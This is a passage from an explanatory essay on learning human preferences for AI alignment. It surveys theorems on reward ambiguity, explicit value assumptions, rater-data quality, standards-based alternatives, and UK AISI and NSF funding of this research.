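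Skalse and Abate's proof of their theorem about discount factors uses extreme cases, and we cannot determine mathematically whether real preferences ever resemble them. The theorem is therefore a weaker reason to give up than it seems.

Several of the open problems concern rewards that agree, meaning they rank all policies in the same order, in more than one environment. Suppose one reward gives the commuter 1 unit when she makes her connection and 0.1 when she misses it, another reverses these values, and both give 0 for everything else. Whatever the chance of making the connection, a policy scores higher under both rewards the more often it takes that route. The two rewards therefore agree on every timetable, although no combination of shaping and scaling turns one into the other. Skalse lists a complete description of such pairs as unsolved. Without it, nobody can build a distance that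 is zero exactly when two rewards agree in every environment.

Other open problems include learning from limited data, handling preferences that change over time, and building more realistic models of humans, such as models of people who plan only a few steps ahead. Most existing theorems also assume one person in a fully observable environment.

The main objection to this work is that it can show what follows from an error without showing which errors people make. Skalse also accepts that it does not address *inner alignment*, the possibly bigger problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal its designers specified.

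### Explicit assumptions about values

A theorem co-authored by Stuart Armstrong shows that behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes, so someone has to supply assumptions that do. Armstrong has tried to write these assumptions down. *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (Future of Life Institute, 2019) describes his plan, in which an AI system does most of the inferring, but people build in the definitions, the assumptions and the method for combining the results.

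The system starts from *partial preferences*. Each consists of a judgement that one thing is better than another and the situation the person had in mind when making it. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic critique, outlines how the system then combines these judgements. It sorts them into levels, with preferences about preferences above ordinary ones, and works from the top down, updating its procedure after each level. It eventually produces a score for every possible history of the world.

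Bob's wish for a cigarette is an ordinary preference. If he also wishes he did not crave cigarettes, that is a preference about a preference, so the system considers it earlier and can give the craving less weight.

The best reason for this approach is that reward learning relies on such assumptions anyway, and writing them down makes them easier to criticise. Boltzmann rationality, for example, implies that whatever Bob does most often is best for him, which few people would accept if someone said it plainly.

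But Bob's behaviour cannot confirm the replacement assumption either. A system that always ranks considered wishes above cravings will misread a man who says he wants to quit only to please his doctor. If the new assumption is false, the observer has resolved the ambiguity by adopting a wrong model of human behaviour.

### More informative data

A fourth group of researchers would change what people are asked and how they answer. Merker and colleagues do this for robots by asking targeted questions. For language models, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists possible experiments in the research agenda for its Alignment Project fund, under *Cognitive Science*. Researchers could give more weight to confident raters, let raters discuss an answer before judging it, give them more time, or let them question the AI system.

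Some of these changes help only with random error. If five independent raters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. If a fluent style misleads them so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single rater. Debate between two copies of a model, which UK AISI also lists, might help because one copy could point out the flaw that the raters missed.

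Some answers may not express a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point to decades of research in which people answered questions without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot from the wording. They examined two collections of ratings used to train language models. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

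Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that researchers should check whether answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. Their result shows that the choice of raters matters a lot. It doesn't show that the remaining raters were right, since people can be consistently wrong.

Combining several kinds of feedback has a similar weakness. Skalse gives the example of people who say they prefer dark chocolate but usually take milk chocolate. Suppose someone favours dark chocolate in 88% of 1,000 survey answers but takes it on only 12% of 1,000 occasions. An observer who applies the Bradley–Terry rule to all 2,000 choices infers that she is indifferent, with a standard error of only 0.045. Neither record supports that conclusion. Comparing the two records separately could reveal that the observer's model of human behaviour is wrong, but pooling them hides the conflict.

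Researchers can also make people fit the human model. Knox's team at the University of Texas at Austin found that people "can be guided toward one model or another" of how to form preferences, according to the university's *Cross-Cutting Edge*. An algorithm that assumes the same model can then interpret their answers better. This reduces misspecification without new psychological research, but it works only if the guidance changes how people report their preferences, not the preferences themselves.

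### Standards in place of inferred preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to making preferences the target of alignment, even if researchers could infer them perfectly. One reason is that a single number cannot represent some choices. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at serious risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security without political freedom. She may prefer neither without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher income in one country would settle the choice, but it may not.

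Standard reward functions also score one step at a time. Going to a café on Tuesday may be worth more to someone who promised a friend on Monday that she would go. The reward cannot reflect this unless the designer realises that the promise matters and includes it in the description of Tuesday's state.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. For a general assistant, they propose training the system to meet a standard of good assistance negotiated by everyone with a stake in it. A good assistant would admit when it was unsure what a person wanted, help them make an informed choice when the options were hard to compare, and refuse to harm others. They argue that much current training already works this way, because raters usually judge whether an answer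 is helpful or harmless rather than report what they want for themselves.

This proposal makes errors in an inferred reward less harmful because the assistant relies less on that reward, but it does not remove the errors. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge, the assistant still has to learn the preferences of each person it helps. It also learns the standard from human judgements, and a rater who overlooks a dangerous mistake in a medical answer will overlook it whether asked "Which do you prefer?" or "Which is more helpful?"

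Skalse argues for keeping rewards because a chess program that only imitates people can become slightly better than they are by combining their best play, but needs something like a reward to maximise if it is to invent new strategies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could agree about chess, which is a narrow task with a known goal. They disagree with Skalse about open-ended tasks, where Skalse expects people to need rewards again once they want AI to do things that nobody knows how to do.

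Critics of the preference-based approach disagree about what should replace it. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) warns that negotiation between people with harmful values may endorse those values, and recommends a minimum standard that nobody can bargain away. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still describes the preference-based approach as the dominant technical paradigm.

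### What would count against each priority

| Priority | Error it would reduce | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Better models of mistakes | Misspecification | The models predict people better, but the inferred rewards are no closer to goals that researchers know |
| Theory | None directly, but it identifies harmful ambiguity and misspecification | Every condition that keeps the reward error small turns out to be false of real people |
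| Explicit assumptions | Ambiguity, and misspecification if the assumptions are true | Equally reasonable assumptions lead to opposite advice in most important cases |
| More informative data | Limited-data error and ambiguity | Well-designed questions still leave the important rival rewards standing, or produce answers that no human model can reconcile |
| Standards for assistants | None directly, but all three do less harm | The assistants repeat their raters' mistakes, or serve people worse than assistants that rely on inferred rewards |

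Kim and colleagues came close to finding evidence against better models of mistakes. Their model of limited foresight improved the predictions but hardly changed the inferred rewards. But nobody knew what the players wanted, so the study could not show whether the inferred rewards had become more accurate.

### Proving theorems and testing people

The same difficulty makes work on human models slow, but a theorist can define the true reward and calculate what an observer would infer. In 2025, Skalse thought that a "mathematical theory of outer alignment" (how to specify what we want from AI) was realistic within one to three years if the work got more attention. That estimate did not assume help from strong AI proof assistants. AI systems can now prove major open conjectures, and software can check the proofs, so the mathematics may go faster.

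AI will probably help less with deciding which model of human behaviour is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that alignment research is full of fuzzy tasks that people find hard to supervise, and that automating them would lead to more undetected, systematic errors than human researchers make. Deciding whether a habit is a mistake or a preference is one of these tasks, because no proof checker can check the answer.

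When the true reward is unknown, experimenters can assign a goal, for example by telling a player where to land a spacecraft, or they can choose questions that have a correct answer. UK AISI does the latter. It assumes that people could in theory know the quality of an AI system's output, even if a rater cannot see it immediately. For example, a program either works or fails, so researchers can check whether its ratings are right.

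Both methods can measure inattention, false beliefs and poor planning. They are much less useful for temptation and changes of mind, because an experimenter cannot assign someone a view on whether smoking is worth the risk. Progress is therefore likely to be fastest on mistakes that almost everyone recognises as mistakes.

Theory can still save experimenters time by showing which errors matter. With plenty of data, a wrong β doesn't change how policies are ranked, but a wrong discount factor may. So an experimenter who can measure only one should usually measure how people discount the future.

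### What funders support

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) reports that the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications and that its funding grew from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025) estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year.

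The first 60 grants cover fields such as learning theory, economics and cognitive science. UK AISI describes three projects in detail. One is building an AI system designed to be safe and easy to inspect, and another aims to make training more predictable. The third, which is the closest to reward learning, applies the economics of incentives to AI and includes a study of how a system adapts to its user's preferences.

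The fund's agenda covers parts of the problem. In *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, UK AISI asks for theoretical models of two obstacles to reward modelling: the limits of human judgement and the failure of reward models to generalise. It also asks for studies of judges who see only part of an AI system's output, as in Lang and colleagues' work. Many of the fund's other questions concern debate and related ways of supervising AI. UK AISI says this reflects what its teams and collaborators have worked on, not a judgement that those areas are more important.

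A second round of UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* was due to open in summer 2026, but the institute now says applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. It expects to offer other academic grants.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) supports work closer to the human model. The NSF award *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment* gives Scott Niekum at the University of Massachusetts Amherst $599,969 for 2025 to 2028 to study what people's stated preferences mean and which sources of error current methods ignore. Another NSF award, *Responsiveness to Heterogeneous Preferences in AI Alignment and Deployment*, supports Paul Gölz at Cornell to measure how much is lost when an algorithm has only noisy comparisons instead of people's true preferences, and to look for methods with better guarantees.

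Few people work on the theory. Skalse said so when advertising the agenda in 2025, but planned to spend at least the next two years or so on a different approach to AI safety.
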